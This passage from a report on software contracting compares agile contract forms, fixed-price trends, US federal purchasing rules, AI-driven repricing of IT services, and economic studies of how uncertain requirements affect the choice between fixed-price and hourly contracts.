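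An ordinary fixed-price contract limits the work mainly by specifying the result. When the parties loosen that limit, they have to tighten at least one of the others.

### Five forms of agile contract

The simplest form is a time-and-materials contract that the client can end at short notice. The client keeps a list of features ranked by importance, the vendor works down it, and the client pays for the hours. The notice period determines how much more the client must spend after deciding to stop. Scrum Inc., a US consultancy led by a co-creator of the agile method Scrum, cut the notice period to a week when it hired a vendor to combine three web platforms into one. Brown and Hegarty (2014), in *Agile Contracts*, report that it paid the vendor at the end of each week and that either side could leave after any weekly review. The contract set clear goals for only the first three weeks.

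The client can also pay a set price for each time-box. For *Contracting in Agile Software Projects*, Zijdemans (2013) interviewed five people at different organisations in the Netherlands. One was a partner at a large professional services firm that charged the same amount per time-box even if the team's hours differed from those agreed. Its clients could leave after a single time-box. The training firm Scrum Manager writes in its guide *Discovering Agile Contracts* (2026) that if the parties agree on the features before each time-box, the vendor may add a premium in case the work takes longer than expected. If they don't agree on the features beforehand, the client is buying a team's time and has to trust the team to use it well.

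According to Milne's *Agile Contracts* (2013), Kent Beck and Dave Cleal proposed a third form, the optional-scope contract, in 1999. In the example from *Contratos de Alcance Opcional* (2011), a Spanish translation of their paper, the client pays $75,000 a month for a team of six for two months. The contract fixes time, price and quality, but not features. Beck and Cleal fix quality because a team under pressure cuts it first. They want automatic tests for every function, and suggest paying an outsider to check whether the code could be simpler. Half-finished features don't count, so the parties should keep each feature small.

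Beck and Cleal raise the objection that a vendor could idle for two months and deliver only a superb login screen. They reply that if the whole project will take a year, the vendor has earned only a sixth of the money and wants the next contract. The client has risked only two months' fees. This incentive is weaker near the end of a project, when the vendor has no next contract to lose. Beck and Cleal concede that their form of contract has no advantage if the client understands the whole problem and the vendor has built a dozen similar systems.

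Under a fourth form, the budget stays fixed and the client can exchange features. The vendor estimates the size of each feature, and the client can add a new one free of charge if it removes unbuilt features of the same size. Scrum Inc. calls this "change for free". A consultant told Zijdemans that each exchange can start an argument about whether the features are the same size. A companion clause, "money for nothing", lets the client finish early by paying the vendor part of the remaining price, which Brown and Hegarty set at 25%. They expect clients to use the clause often because, they say, 65% of features provide little or no value, but they give no source for this.

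The Danish government's K03, a standard contract for large agile projects, also fixes time and cost but guarantees part of the result. Its drafters explain in SCL's *Agile Contracting* (2013) that the client divides its requirements into mandatory ones, which the vendor must deliver, and others, which the vendor must only try to deliver. For a company website, for example, letting staff publish a list of news items might be mandatory, while letting visitors sort the list would be optional. Denmark had a reason to make features optional, according to a state IT buyer in Crisp's *Inteviewing Christian Vindinge Rasmussen about Agile Contracts* (2010), because a finance ministry investigation in 2007 had found that up to 60% of features were unneeded even in projects that ran well.

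In the fifth form, the parties agree on a target cost and share any overrun. InfoQ's *Agile Contracts* (2009) gives the example of an 80-hour job at $200 an hour, which would normally cost $16,000. The client pays a fixed $8,000 plus $100 an hour. If the job takes 120 hours, the client pays $20,000 instead of $24,000. If it takes 60, the client pays $14,000, and the vendor earns about $233 an hour.

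Zijdemans describes a German version, adVANTAGE, that applies the same idea to each time-box. The client pays only for the days worked if the vendor finishes early, and gets a discount on any days beyond the estimate, 40% in the published example. The vendor in the earlier example, which charges $1,000 for a day that costs it $800, would receive $600 for each extra day and lose $200, compared with losing $800 under a fixed price and making $200 under time and materials. Both versions give the vendor a reason to work efficiently, but also to overestimate the work.

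| Contract | Limit on result | Limit on effort | Who may change priorities | Limit on duration | If money runs out before the features do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-and-materials with short notice | None | None until the client stops | Client, at any time | Notice period | Work stops, perhaps with features half built |
| Price per time-box | None, or a short list for each time-box | Set price for each time-box | Client, between time-boxes | One time-box, renewable | Client buys no more time-boxes |
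| Optional scope | Quality only | Set price for a set team | Client, as work proceeds | Short contract, such as two months | Unbuilt features wait for another contract |
| Fixed budget, exchangeable features | Total size of the features, sometimes with a guaranteed core | Fixed budget | Client, by exchanging features of equal size | End date, with early exit | Lowest-ranked features drop out, but the vendor still owes any guaranteed ones |
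| Target cost | Features behind the target | Target, with shared overruns | Client, though added work raises the target | Often a deadline | Both sides bear part of the extra cost, up to any agreed maximum |

The client chooses what to build next under all five forms, and the vendor mostly decides how to build it. According to TechFAR Hub, a US government site about buying digital services, every time-box in a US public contract must fall within the general goal of the original contract, and work beyond that goal generally requires a new contract.

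The parties can easily overlook the last column of the table when signing. Under a fixed budget, the agreed features may take longer than estimated even if none were exchanged. Scrum Manager notes that the parties can then apply fixed-price rules, so that the vendor finishes at its own expense, or treat the budget as a maximum. They should choose between these options before the money runs out.

### A client that stops after four months

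Suppose a bank has $600,000 to spend on a loan-approval system over six months. The vendor supplies five people at $1,000 a day each, so a two-week time-box costs $50,000. The budget buys 12 time-boxes, which fill the six months if each month is counted as four weeks. The bank ranks eight features, and the vendor expects them to take all 12 time-boxes.

In the third month, the regulator introduces a new affordability test. The vendor expects it to take one time-box, so the bank moves it up the list and removes the management reports, which are the same size. The feature for recording decisions takes three time-boxes instead of two.

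| Feature, in order of rank | Estimated time-boxes | State after month four |
|---|---|---|
| Take applications | 2 | Working |
| Check credit records | 2 | Working |
| Record decisions and reasons | 2 | Working, but took 3 |
| Apply the new affordability test | 1 | Working, added in month three |
| Flag doubtful applications | 1 | Not started |
| Handle joint applicants | 1 | Not started |
| Write letters to applicants | 1 | Not started |
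| Produce management reports | 1 | Removed |
| Accept applications from brokers | 2 | Not started |

The bank has now paid $400,000 for eight time-boxes. The remaining features need five more, but the budget covers only four, so the bank could not finish the brokers' feature without more money. The bank stops the work because it decides that its staff can write the letters and handle joint applicants by hand, and that the other features are not worth $200,000.

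If the bank pays by the time-box and can leave after any of them, it owes nothing more and keeps $200,000. The result is the same if it has signed two-month optional-scope contracts, since it doesn't sign the third. A "money for nothing" clause at 25% would cost it another $50,000. Under adVANTAGE with a 40% discount, the extra time-box spent recording decisions would have cost $30,000 instead of $50,000, so the bank would have paid $380,000 in all.

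The vendor makes $10,000 on each time-box, so it loses $40,000 in profit on the four that the bank cancels. The 25% fee more than covers this. Milne describes a fee based on the profit the vendor would have expected from the remaining work, which here would be $40,000. With no fee, the vendor has less reason to tell the bank that the bank already has enough features. After the cancellation, the vendor also has to find other work for five people who cost it $40,000 every two weeks.

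After four months of a waterfall project, the bank might have an approved specification, a design and some untested code. Under the agile contract, it has a system that can process a loan for a single applicant. It would have much less if it had ranked the features badly, for instance by putting the brokers' feature ahead of the one that records decisions.

The bank also needs the legal right to use and change the code. Participants at a workshop Zijdemans held asked how these rights pass to the client when the vendor delivers in instalments. The client is safest if the rights pass with each payment. Otherwise, it could end up with working software that it has no right to hand to another vendor.

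### What clients and vendors report

The newer contract forms seem to be more common in articles than in practice. For *Insights on Agile Contracting* (2024), De Brock, Tsilionis and Mogilnijs reviewed 28 papers and interviewed eight practitioners. All eight named time-and-materials contracts as a type used for agile projects, and five named fixed-price contracts. Only one named a price per time-box, and one named a fixed price with open features. Five complained that clients didn't understand agile development, and four complained that clients insisted on fixing the price, features or deadline.

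Zijdemans found similar reluctance in 2013. An agile coach who taught "money for nothing" in courses said that people rarely used it. The partner at the professional services firm had never seen it in a contract, and thought clients found it very hard to give up a feature even when it added little value. The bank in the example saved $200,000 only because it gave up features it had once wanted. These groups of interviewees were small, and most of the people in them worked for vendors or as consultants, so they may have been quick to blame clients.

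Agile contracts also take up a lot of the client's time, because someone has to rank the features, answer questions and try each new version. The partner told Zijdemans that a client who came in more than once a week was doing well. Even Scrum Inc., which teaches agile methods, found that managing its vendor's list of features alongside its own took extra effort, and that its staff needed discipline to keep trying the draft website. De Brock and colleagues recommend a clause stating that the project depends on the right people being "sufficiently available". They admit it is hard to enforce, since the people who know the business best are usually the busiest, and suggest placing the developers in the client's offices instead.

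One consultant told Zijdemans that clients have too little trust before signing, when they demand a complete specification, and too much afterwards, when they let the invoices pile up. The agile coach wanted clients to be present almost daily at first and to give the team more freedom once it had performed well. Developers welcomed clients at demonstrations and planning meetings but sometimes resisted their presence at other meetings, which they took as a sign of distrust.

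The coach also saw a danger that a vendor sure of only the next few time-boxes may leave faults uncorrected and documentation unwritten, because neither omission shows in a demonstration. This is a problem for Beck and Cleal, who rely on short contracts to keep the vendor honest. Their quality rules have to counter the vendor's short-term outlook, and the client needs someone who can check that the vendor follows them.

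*Outsourcing Agile Projects with Time-and-Material Contracts* (2026) describes a more successful case, in which a Danish government agency outsourced an agile project on a time-and-materials basis. The study attributes clients' usual reluctance to the dominance of fixed prices and to uncertainty about how to get value without harming the vendor's interests. It analyses the agency's success in terms of trust and control. The case shows that a public client can manage such an arrangement, though not how often these arrangements work. In the US, TechFAR Hub's *Contract design* also stresses control. It tells agencies that pay by the hour to hold vendors to the schedule of time-boxes and to take part in the work themselves, and encourages them to move to fixed prices once they know what the work costs.

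### Whether the right to stop makes up for the risk

Critics object that these contracts make the client bear the risk of overruns and supervise the vendor. SCL's *Towards a New IT Model Contract* argues that De Beers could have fared far worse under time and materials, because clients on such contracts cannot tell whether they are getting value for money. The law firm Mintz (2021) recommends a price per time-box where possible, but says this makes the total cost more predictable only if the client has someone experienced to manage the number and content of the time-boxes.

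Defenders of agile contracts reply that the client can stop early and keep the software that already works. The client can also judge value by trying the product every two weeks instead of relying on timesheets. At De Beers, early versions might have exposed Atos's misunderstandings before the end of 2007, but De Beers's busy diamond experts would have had to find time to try them.

The right to stop limits the loss only if the client uses it. One bad time-box costs the bank $50,000, but if it keeps hoping the next one will be better, it can still spend the whole $600,000. Leaving may also be hard even when the contract allows it. The agile coach told Zijdemans that a client paying by the hour thinks it is free to leave, but cannot have another vendor take over its system the next day.

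Fixed-price contracts also require supervision. *Fixed Scope Mirage*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that they too use up the time of the client's staff, which people tend to leave out when they compare prices. The right to stop is probably worth the extra supervision for a client with capable people to spare, but a client without them takes on the overrun risk and gets little in return.

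### A promised result or only promised effort

German law distinguishes between a works contract, in which the vendor owes a finished piece of work, and a services contract, in which it owes only its services. If a bank's credit check fails a month after the project ends, the vendor's duty to repair it may depend on which of these it promised. According to IR Global's *Schulte Riesenkampff wins in landmark litigation on agile software programming (SCRUM method)*, a works contract favours the client, which gets a formal acceptance step and statutory warranties. The lack of such warranties in a services contract favours the vendor.

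Agile projects are hard to classify because the client keeps deciding what the result should be. In the case that IR Global describes, the lower court treated a Scrum project as a works contract, according to student slides from SoSy-Lab, a German software research group. The slides are a second-hand source. According to them, the appeal ruling of August 2017 treated the planning as a service and the programming as a work, with much depending on how the parties had behaved in practice. Lawyers are still debating the subject. Howe's *OLG Frankfurt* (2025) discusses a ruling from the same appeal court on the legal nature of a software development contract.

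How a client pays doesn't determine whether the vendor owes a result or only effort. In *Wie gehen Verträge mit Scrum?*, Foegen, Gansser and colleagues (2013) treat these as two of three independent choices, the third being who sets the priorities. A vendor can charge by the hour and still owe a result, or charge a fixed sum and owe only effort. In *The art of the agile deal*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warns clients not to rely on a vendor's talk of partnership and says the parties should agree on the outputs and document them.

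The client and vendor can limit work whose result is left open by agreeing on an acceptance test for each feature just before the vendor builds it, so that the vendor promises a series of small results. Under K03, the vendor instead promises a result for the mandatory requirements and effort for the rest. The demonstration at the end of each time-box is meant to reveal faults quickly and carries no penalties. The client can withdraw at any time if it pays for the work done and, where relevant, pays compensation.

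K03 works only if the client is strict about which requirements it marks as mandatory. The parties describe even these requirements in general terms when they sign, and work out the details later. A client that marks everything as mandatory has in effect bought a vaguely specified system at a fixed price, and may have the same dispute as De Beers and Atos over how much work a few lines of description cover.

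## How far contracting practice has moved

The published figures don't show a general move away from fixed prices. Most samples of software contracts contain more fixed-price contracts than any other kind, and one of India's largest vendors still earns more than half its revenue from them. In 2026 the US government made fixed-price contracts its default. Agile development has spread without displacing them, partly because a client can buy agile work at a fixed price. AI is now giving vendors and clients new reasons to abandon hourly billing.

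### Fixed prices in published samples

Fink and Lichtenstein (2014), in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, collected the share of each contract type from nine sets of studies. Two of the samples are tiny. One has 17 contracts, all fixed-price, and the other has 15, of which 40% were fixed-price. The table lists the other seven by researcher. Its last column gives the fixed-price share excluding mixed contracts.

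| Researchers | Published | Projects | Fixed price | Time-and-materials | Mixed | Fixed price, leaving out mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Duflo | 2000 | 230 | 58% | 15% | 27% | 79% |
| Gopal and colleagues | 2003 | 93 | 59% | 41% | – | 59% |
| Ethiraj and colleagues | 2005 | 138 | 61% | 39% | – | 61% |
| Gefen and colleagues | 2008 | 270 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| Tiwana | 2010 | 120 | 74% | 26% | – | 74% |
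| Ramachandran and Gopal | 2010 | 85 | 61% | 39% | – | 61% |
| Gopal and Koka | 2010, 2012 | 105 | about 60% | about 40% | – | about 60% |

Fixed-price contracts are the majority in all seven samples, but the samples are less alike than the fixed-price column suggests. Banerjee and Duflo's sample of projects from the Indian software industry has almost the same fixed-price share as Gopal's, but hourly contracts were nearly three times as common in Gopal's because Banerjee and Duflo counted mixed contracts separately. Similarly, Dongus grouped capped contracts with fixed-price ones, but another researcher could reasonably group them with hourly contracts.

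The table can't show a trend in either direction, even though its figures are 58% for 2000 and 74% for 2010. The samples come from different clients and vendors, who may have differed just as much if studied in the same year. The dates are also those of publication. The contracts in the 2008 sample appear to be the ones that Fink and colleagues examined, which a bank signed between 2000 and 2003. The latest of these studies came out in 2012, so the table doesn't cover contracts signed since then.

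The percentages also count each contract equally, whatever its value. If a client signs six fixed-price contracts worth $100,000 each and four hourly contracts worth $500,000 each, 60% of the contracts are fixed-price, but they account for only 23% of the spending. This may matter because Gopal and colleagues found that hourly projects tended to be larger.

Small vendors have a strong reason to prefer hourly payment, because one bad project could ruin them. *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations* (Rathinam, 2004) predicted this preference, but its survey of firms at a technology park in Thiruvananthapuram, India, found more fixed-price than hourly contracts among the 48 it covered. About 30% of the contracts were for transcribing business and medical records, so this is weak evidence about software. The survey is more useful for showing that an agreed figure may not be final. The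 parties revised the hours or the cost in more than half the cases, though by an average of only about 5% of total spending.

### Infosys since 2001

One vendor's accounts show a trend better, provided it classifies its contracts the same way each year. Infosys, a large Indian vendor with clients mainly in North America and Europe, has described its contracts to investors for decades. In May 2001, three months after the meeting that produced the Agile Manifesto, Rediff's *Infosys for fixed-price, fixed-time projects* (2001) reported that the company planned to take on more work at a fixed price instead of by the hour. Its managers argued that this would reduce the client's risk and could raise Infosys's profit margin on projects it ran efficiently.

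In its annual filing for US investors that year, Infosys described fixed-price contracts as typical for software development. It sent two to five people to the client's site to settle the scope, and they then supervised a team of 10 to 50 in India. Infosys tried to get the client to approve the specification, design and acceptance tests early, which made sense because most of the programmers were thousands of miles away. But it didn't treat the specification as final. A few people stayed with the client to track changes, and the work typically included prototypes and pilot versions.

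Twenty-five years later, Infosys reported that fixed-price contracts brought in 54% of its revenue in the year to March 2026, the same share as the year before. Total revenue grew by almost 10%, so fixed-price revenue grew at about the same rate. The statements from 2001 describe a plan and a usual practice, so we can't tell from them whether the share has risen since then, or by how much. They do show that the company wanted to move towards fixed prices just as agile writers were arguing for more flexible contracts.

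The 54% includes maintenance as well as custom development, because Infosys also maintains existing systems for a fixed fee. This differs from promising to build a specified new system. If a bank pays $50,000 a month to keep its loan software running, nobody has to specify next month's faults in advance. The other 46% includes some work that clients pay for by the unit rather than by the hour.

Infosys is also unusually well placed to offer fixed prices. Its ten largest customers provide only about a fifth of its revenue, so it can spread the risk of overruns over many projects. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what smaller vendors do.

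Customers can generally end their contracts with Infosys early, typically by paying a penalty, but the company reports in its accounts that they have generally not done so without cause. This statement covers work in the company's backlog and leaves out most hourly contracts, which clients may end more readily.

### The return to fixed prices in US government purchasing

US federal policy on fixed-price contracts has gone back and forth. The Defense Department once preferred them, to control rising costs on large programmes. According to Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but It Often Rhymes* (2026), a law firm's commentary, Congress came to accept that such contracts "may not be suitable for all acquisitions", and the department loosened its rule in 2022. The executive order of April 2026 reversed that change and also covers civilian agencies.

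The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), mainly targets cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the vendor's allowable costs and often a profit. According to the order, the government committed about $120 billion to such contracts for consulting alone in fiscal 2024. The same restrictions apply to time-and-materials contracts. Purchasing officers must justify them in writing, and each agency had 90 days to review its ten largest contracts without a fixed price and try to renegotiate them.

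*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), guidance issued in June by four senior purchasing officials, requires the head of most civilian agencies to approve any hourly contract worth $10 million or more. The threshold is $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security, $35 million at NASA and $100 million at the Defense Department. Research contracts and emergency work are exempt. Below the thresholds, the purchasing officer still has to explain why an hourly contract is appropriate and how the agency plans to move to fixed prices for similar work in future.

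An agency can still leave its requirements open, but the guidance gives it a reason to use the mixed contracts that many banks and vendors already use. In a mixed contract, only the part without a fixed price counts towards the approval threshold. A civilian agency buying a $15 million system entirely by the hour would need approval from the head of the agency. It would not need that approval if it spent $6 million by the hour on requirements and design and bought the rest for a fixed $9 million.

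Rhodes and colleagues apply the same thresholds to fixed payments for a set level of effort, so an agency can't avoid the rule just by paying that way for a team's time. A price per time-box would probably count as such a payment if the agency had not agreed what the team would deliver. If the parties agreed on the features and an acceptance test for each time-box, the agency would have a better case for calling the price fixed.

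A contracting rule does not change practice right away. According to another law firm's commentary, Faegre Drinker's *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts*, earlier administrations adopted similar policies "with mixed results". Agencies also have until July 2027 to justify existing contracts that had at least 18 months left to run in July 2026.

The White House budget office is pressing agencies to buy less custom work. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* reports the office's finding that agencies spent more than $130 billion in fiscal 2024 on non-commercial versions of common services, much of it through cost-reimbursement contracts. That total includes building operations as well as information technology, so readers can't tell from it how agencies paid for software. An agency that buys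 a ready-made product avoids much of the difficulty of specifying a new one, but it may have to change its procedures to fit the product.

### Agile work at a fixed price

Governments have accepted agile development more readily than open-ended payment, and British, Danish and US public buyers can all pay a fixed price for agile work. Interviews with practitioners by De Brock and colleagues suggest that private practice is similar. The spread of agile methods is therefore poor evidence of a move to hourly contracts. Many clients may have changed how their vendors work while their purchasing departments kept asking for a fixed price.

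Conversely, a steady share of fixed-price contracts can hide a real change. The bank that planned to spend $600,000 on a loan-approval system could sign one fixed-price contract for the whole system, or agree a fixed price of $50,000 for the features in each of 12 time-boxes. The vendor could report $600,000 of fixed-price revenue either way. But the single contract requires the parties to specify everything before they start, while time-boxes let them specify two weeks' work at a time, and the bank can change its mind about the rest without a change request.

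So the figures are evidence against a general shift from fixed prices to hourly payment, but they don't show whether clients now fix the price of smaller pieces of work. To find out, researchers would need to know how much work each price covers and how far ahead of the work the parties agree on it. The studies that Fink and Lichtenstein collected record the length or size of projects, but neither shows whether a project had one price or many.

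### How AI is changing the price of software work

A vendor paid by the hour bills less for a project when its staff work faster. In the earlier example, the project takes 1,000 days, and the vendor charges $1,000 a day and spends $800. If AI tools cut the work to 700 days and cost the vendor $40,000, the vendor's total spending is $600,000.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
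| Either contract, before AI | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Hourly, at the old rate | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixed price, unchanged | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Fixed price, renegotiated to $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

If the vendor keeps its old rate, the client gets all of the saving and the vendor's profit halves. To keep its profit at $200,000, the vendor would have to raise its rate to about $1,143 a day, which is hard to explain to a client who has heard that AI makes software cheaper. If the contract has a fixed price and that price doesn't change, the vendor keeps the whole saving, at least until the client notices that the work costs less.

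Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, reported in September that companies were increasingly revisiting contracts before their renewal dates because AI had reduced the time and staff needed. According to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), the investment bank Nomura expects falling prices due to AI to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by about 3–4% in the current fiscal year. Nomura thinks the pressure could ease within two or three quarters.

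Vendors are also changing what they charge for. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) reported in August that Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCLTech and Cognizant were increasingly tying their fees to outcomes instead of hours, while clients demanded steep price cuts. Business Standard's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* (2026) described newer deals that link payment to measurable business results. Malik's *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (2026) presented the trend as a move away from both fixed-price and hourly contracts.

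Under an ordinary fixed price, a bank pays the vendor of a loan-approval system once the system meets the specification, even if the bank's staff hardly use it. Under an outcome price, the bank might instead pay $20 for each application that the system handles without a clerk. If the vendor expects 50,000 such applications, it expects to earn $1 million. If interest rates rise and 30% fewer people apply for loans, it earns $700,000, even though the software works as planned.

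The parties no longer need to list every feature, but they must define the outcome precisely. For example, they must decide whether an application counts if the system approves it and a clerk later reverses the decision. If they define the outcome carelessly, they would reward the vendor for a system that approves doubtful loans without human review. A simple count of applications would also leave out requirements that nobody could write down at the start, such as how many applications to flag, though these would still matter.

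Vendors and clients had also tried outcome pricing before AI made hourly billing awkward. Fink and Lichtenstein list a sample of 15 contracts from 2010 or earlier, about a quarter of which used other pricing mechanisms, including payment for performance and shares of profit. The sample is too small to show how common these mechanisms were.

The recent change may take years to show up in vendors' accounts. In March 2026, Infosys had a backlog of about 1.3 trillion rupees, excluding most hourly and per-unit contracts, and expected to complete only about half of it within a year. Its fixed-price share had not yet changed. Even a large shift might be hard to see in that share, because a fee for each processed application could count as per-unit rather than fixed-price payment.

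AI tools bring back some of the old risks. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word, and makers of coding tools charge by subscription, by usage or both. Usage charges work much like an hourly rate, since the buyer pays for every attempt, including failed ones. A flat subscription moves the risk of failed attempts to the toolmaker, which may respond by limiting how much each customer can use. A toolmaker could also charge only for finished tasks, but would then need to agree with the customer on what counts as finished.

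A vendor that sells software at a fixed price but pays for AI by usage bears the risk of using more AI than it planned. In the example, the vendor that renegotiated its price to $800,000 had allowed $40,000 for AI. If usage is three times what it expected, the AI bill rises to $120,000 and its profit falls from $200,000 to $120,000. It could instead pass the AI bill on to the client, who would then pay an open-ended amount for AI on top of a fixed price for the vendor's staff.

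## Whether uncertain requirements decide the type of contract

Some clients know what they need, so fixed prices could remain common even if the agile argument is right. A better test of that argument is whether clients with uncertain requirements pay by the hour more often than other clients. Studies of real contracts suggest that they do, but the link is weak, and in data from after 2001 researchers can't distinguish it from chance.

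### Saving costs or making changes easy

Economists expect each type of contract to suit some projects. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled how private clients pay for buildings, comparing a fixed price with a cost-plus contract, under which the client pays the vendor's costs and a fee, much as it does under time and materials. A vendor with a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to cut costs, but the two sides have to negotiate every change. The vendor knows better than the client what a change will cost and can use this to ask for too much, so they may haggle for weeks or drop a worthwhile change. Under cost-plus, the vendor has little reason to cut costs but also little reason to resist changes.

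Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, set out a simpler version of the model. Let q be the chance that something comes up that the specification doesn't cover. Let L be the extra value that haggling then destroys under a fixed price, and S the amount that a fixed price saves on the building work. For a given specification, cost-plus is better when

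qL > S.

The client can lower q by writing a fuller specification, but this costs money, and more of it for a complex project. In the model, clients with complex projects therefore leave more gaps, which makes cost-plus more attractive to them.

Take the 1,000-day software project again, with a vendor that spends $800 a day. Suppose the vendor works efficiently enough under a fixed price to finish in 900 days, which saves $80,000. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client spends an extra $40,000 checking the vendor's work. Agreeing on a change costs the two sides $10,000 in estimates, meetings and delay under a fixed price, but $2,000 under time and materials. The table adds up what both sides spend, because the price only determines how they share it. It leaves out the work on the changes themselves, which costs the same under either contract.

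| Number of changes | Total cost, fixed price | Total cost, time-and-materials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $720,000 | $840,000 |
| 5 | $770,000 | $850,000 |
| 15 | $870,000 | $870,000 |
| 30 | $1,020,000 | $900,000 |

With no changes, the fixed-price contract is $120,000 cheaper. Each change reduces this advantage by $8,000, so the two contracts cost the same at 15 changes, and beyond that hourly payment is cheaper. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed figures. If negotiating a change under a fixed price cost $5,000 instead of $10,000, the break-even point would rise to 40 changes. Two clients that both expect 20 changes could therefore sensibly choose different contracts.

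Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated these costs for highway paving. They found that adapting contracts after signing cost 7.5–14% of the winning bid. *Auctions versus negotiations*, a paper on inefficient renegotiation, quotes another of their estimates, that renegotiation costs between 55 cents and about two dollars for every dollar of change. If the software project had the same renegotiation costs, and hourly changes cost nothing to agree, hourly payment would become cheaper than a fixed price once the changes were worth between $60,000 and $218,000, or 6–22% of the original $1 million price. Paving contracts are only a rough guide to software, but they suggest that renegotiating a change can cost as much as the change itself.

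The model has some support from a study of private building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis found that clients were more likely to negotiate with a chosen builder when the project was complex, and to invite competing bids when it was simple. This is only indirect evidence about payment, based on the fact that clients usually combine bidding with a fixed price and negotiation with cost-plus. Public clients in the same region used competitive bidding for 97% of their building projects. A client that must invite competing bids under its purchasing rules will probably get a fixed price, however uncertain its requirements are.

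### Ninety-three projects at an Indian vendor

Gopal and colleagues tested similar ideas on software in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (2003), using data on 93 projects from a leading Indian vendor. The paper misdescribed the sample, which *Erratum to "Contracts in Offshore Software Development"* corrects to 55 fixed-price and 38 time-and-materials contracts.

According to Guo's *Week 7_Gopal et al.(2003)*, a summary for a university seminar, Gopal et al. considered four influences on the contract: the risks of the development work, the client's knowledge, each side's bargaining power, and market conditions. They used several questionnaire items for each variable to check that the answers were consistent. The study's measure of requirements uncertainty therefore depends on respondents' judgement, and a respondent who called the requirements uncertain may partly have been describing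 how much trouble the project caused.

Time-and-materials contracts were more likely when the requirements were uncertain, when the team was large, and when the vendor had difficulty finding and keeping staff. The staffing problem has little to do with what the client knows. A vendor that may lose key programmers halfway through a project can't predict how many hours the work will take, even from a perfect specification, so it has good reason to avoid a fixed price.

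Fink and Lichtenstein point out that larger projects in this sample were more likely to be paid by the hour even after Gopal and colleagues had controlled for uncertain requirements, so the effect of size was partly separate from uncertainty. The study therefore supports the claim that uncertainty pushes the parties towards hourly payment, but also shows that other factors do.

Gopal and colleagues found that the vendor earned higher profits under time and materials, even after controlling for other project characteristics. This is odd if the contract mainly allocates risk, because a vendor would normally expect to earn more when it bears overruns than when the client does. The difference could come from slack work that the client pays for, of the kind Kautz's interviewees described, or from weak bargaining by the clients that paid by the hour. Some characteristics that the vendor knew about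 before signing also affected its profit under either type of contract, so its prices had not offset their effects.

The sample covers one vendor in one country, and it can't show why clients accepted a particular type of contract. A client may have accepted hourly payment because it wanted freedom to change its mind, or because the vendor refused to offer anything else.

### Why larger projects are more often hourly

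Fink and Lichtenstein (2014) investigated why size matters, using 237 of the bank's contracts from 2000 to 2003. Of these, 180 were fixed-price and 57 were hourly. Prices ranged from about $2,000 to $2.8 million and averaged $272,000.

More expensive projects were more likely to be hourly, but longer ones were not. The results imply that about 22% of contracts at a typical price would be hourly, compared with about 41% at ten times that price. (This assumes that the researchers used base-10 logarithms, as the spread of their figures suggests.)

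Fink and Lichtenstein argue that a large project has too many interactions between functions to plan in detail at a reasonable cost, so the parties plan less per dollar of work. The vendor then can't estimate its costs well enough to name a price. To test this, they measured how detailed each plan was by dividing the number of milestones in the contract by its price. They counted payment dates, delivery dates and other checkpoints, such as compulsory meetings, as milestones.

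More expensive projects had fewer milestones per dollar, and contracts with fewer milestones per dollar were more often hourly. Once Fink and Lichtenstein controlled for milestones per dollar and for the bank's earlier dealings with the vendor, the effect of price shrank by more than two-thirds, and what remained could easily have been due to chance. They concluded that a project's size affects the type of contract through how detailed the plan is.

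The measure has two weaknesses. It divides the number of milestones by the contract price, so a $100,000 contract with five milestones scores 0.05 per $1,000, while a $1 million contract with ten scores only 0.01. The larger project looks less detailed despite having twice as many milestones. The count also includes payment dates, which fixed-price contracts need for instalments, whereas a vendor working by the hour can bill for the hours worked. These dates may therefore result from the choice of a fixed price and be a poor guide to how well the work was planned. When Fink and Lichtenstein used the plain number of milestones in one of their analyses, which still included payment dates, contracts with more milestones were again less likely to be hourly.

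The bank could sometimes keep a large project at a fixed price by planning it in detail. One of its 30 largest contracts was for improving an existing system. The parties could refer to that system to describe the changes precisely at little cost, and they agreed on a fixed price. A contract's price generally made less difference to its type when the plan was more detailed. The type of contract may therefore depend on how much it costs to write a good specification, with the project's size as a rough sign of that cost.

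Vendors may not agree that large projects call for hourly payment. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) found that vendors preferred fixed prices for larger and longer projects, according to Fink and Lichtenstein's review of earlier research.

### Samples from before and after 2001

In *Transaction cost economics and industry maturity in IT outsourcing*, Dongus, Yetton and colleagues (2014) averaged the results of 29 studies in a meta-analysis. The studies drew on 23 independent samples, with 6,343 outsourced IT projects in total. The researchers defined uncertainty broadly, including complexity and project size as well as uncertain requirements and technology.

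Across the samples, the average correlation between uncertainty and time-and-materials (hourly) contracts was 0.10. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated, and a correlation of 1 that every uncertain project was hourly and every other project had a fixed price. If half of all projects are uncertain and half are hourly, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of the uncertain projects are hourly, compared with 45% of the others.

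Dongus and colleagues then divided the samples by the average year of their projects, leaving out one they could not date. In the 12 samples with an average year of 2001 or earlier, the correlation was 0.14. In the 10 later ones it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant.

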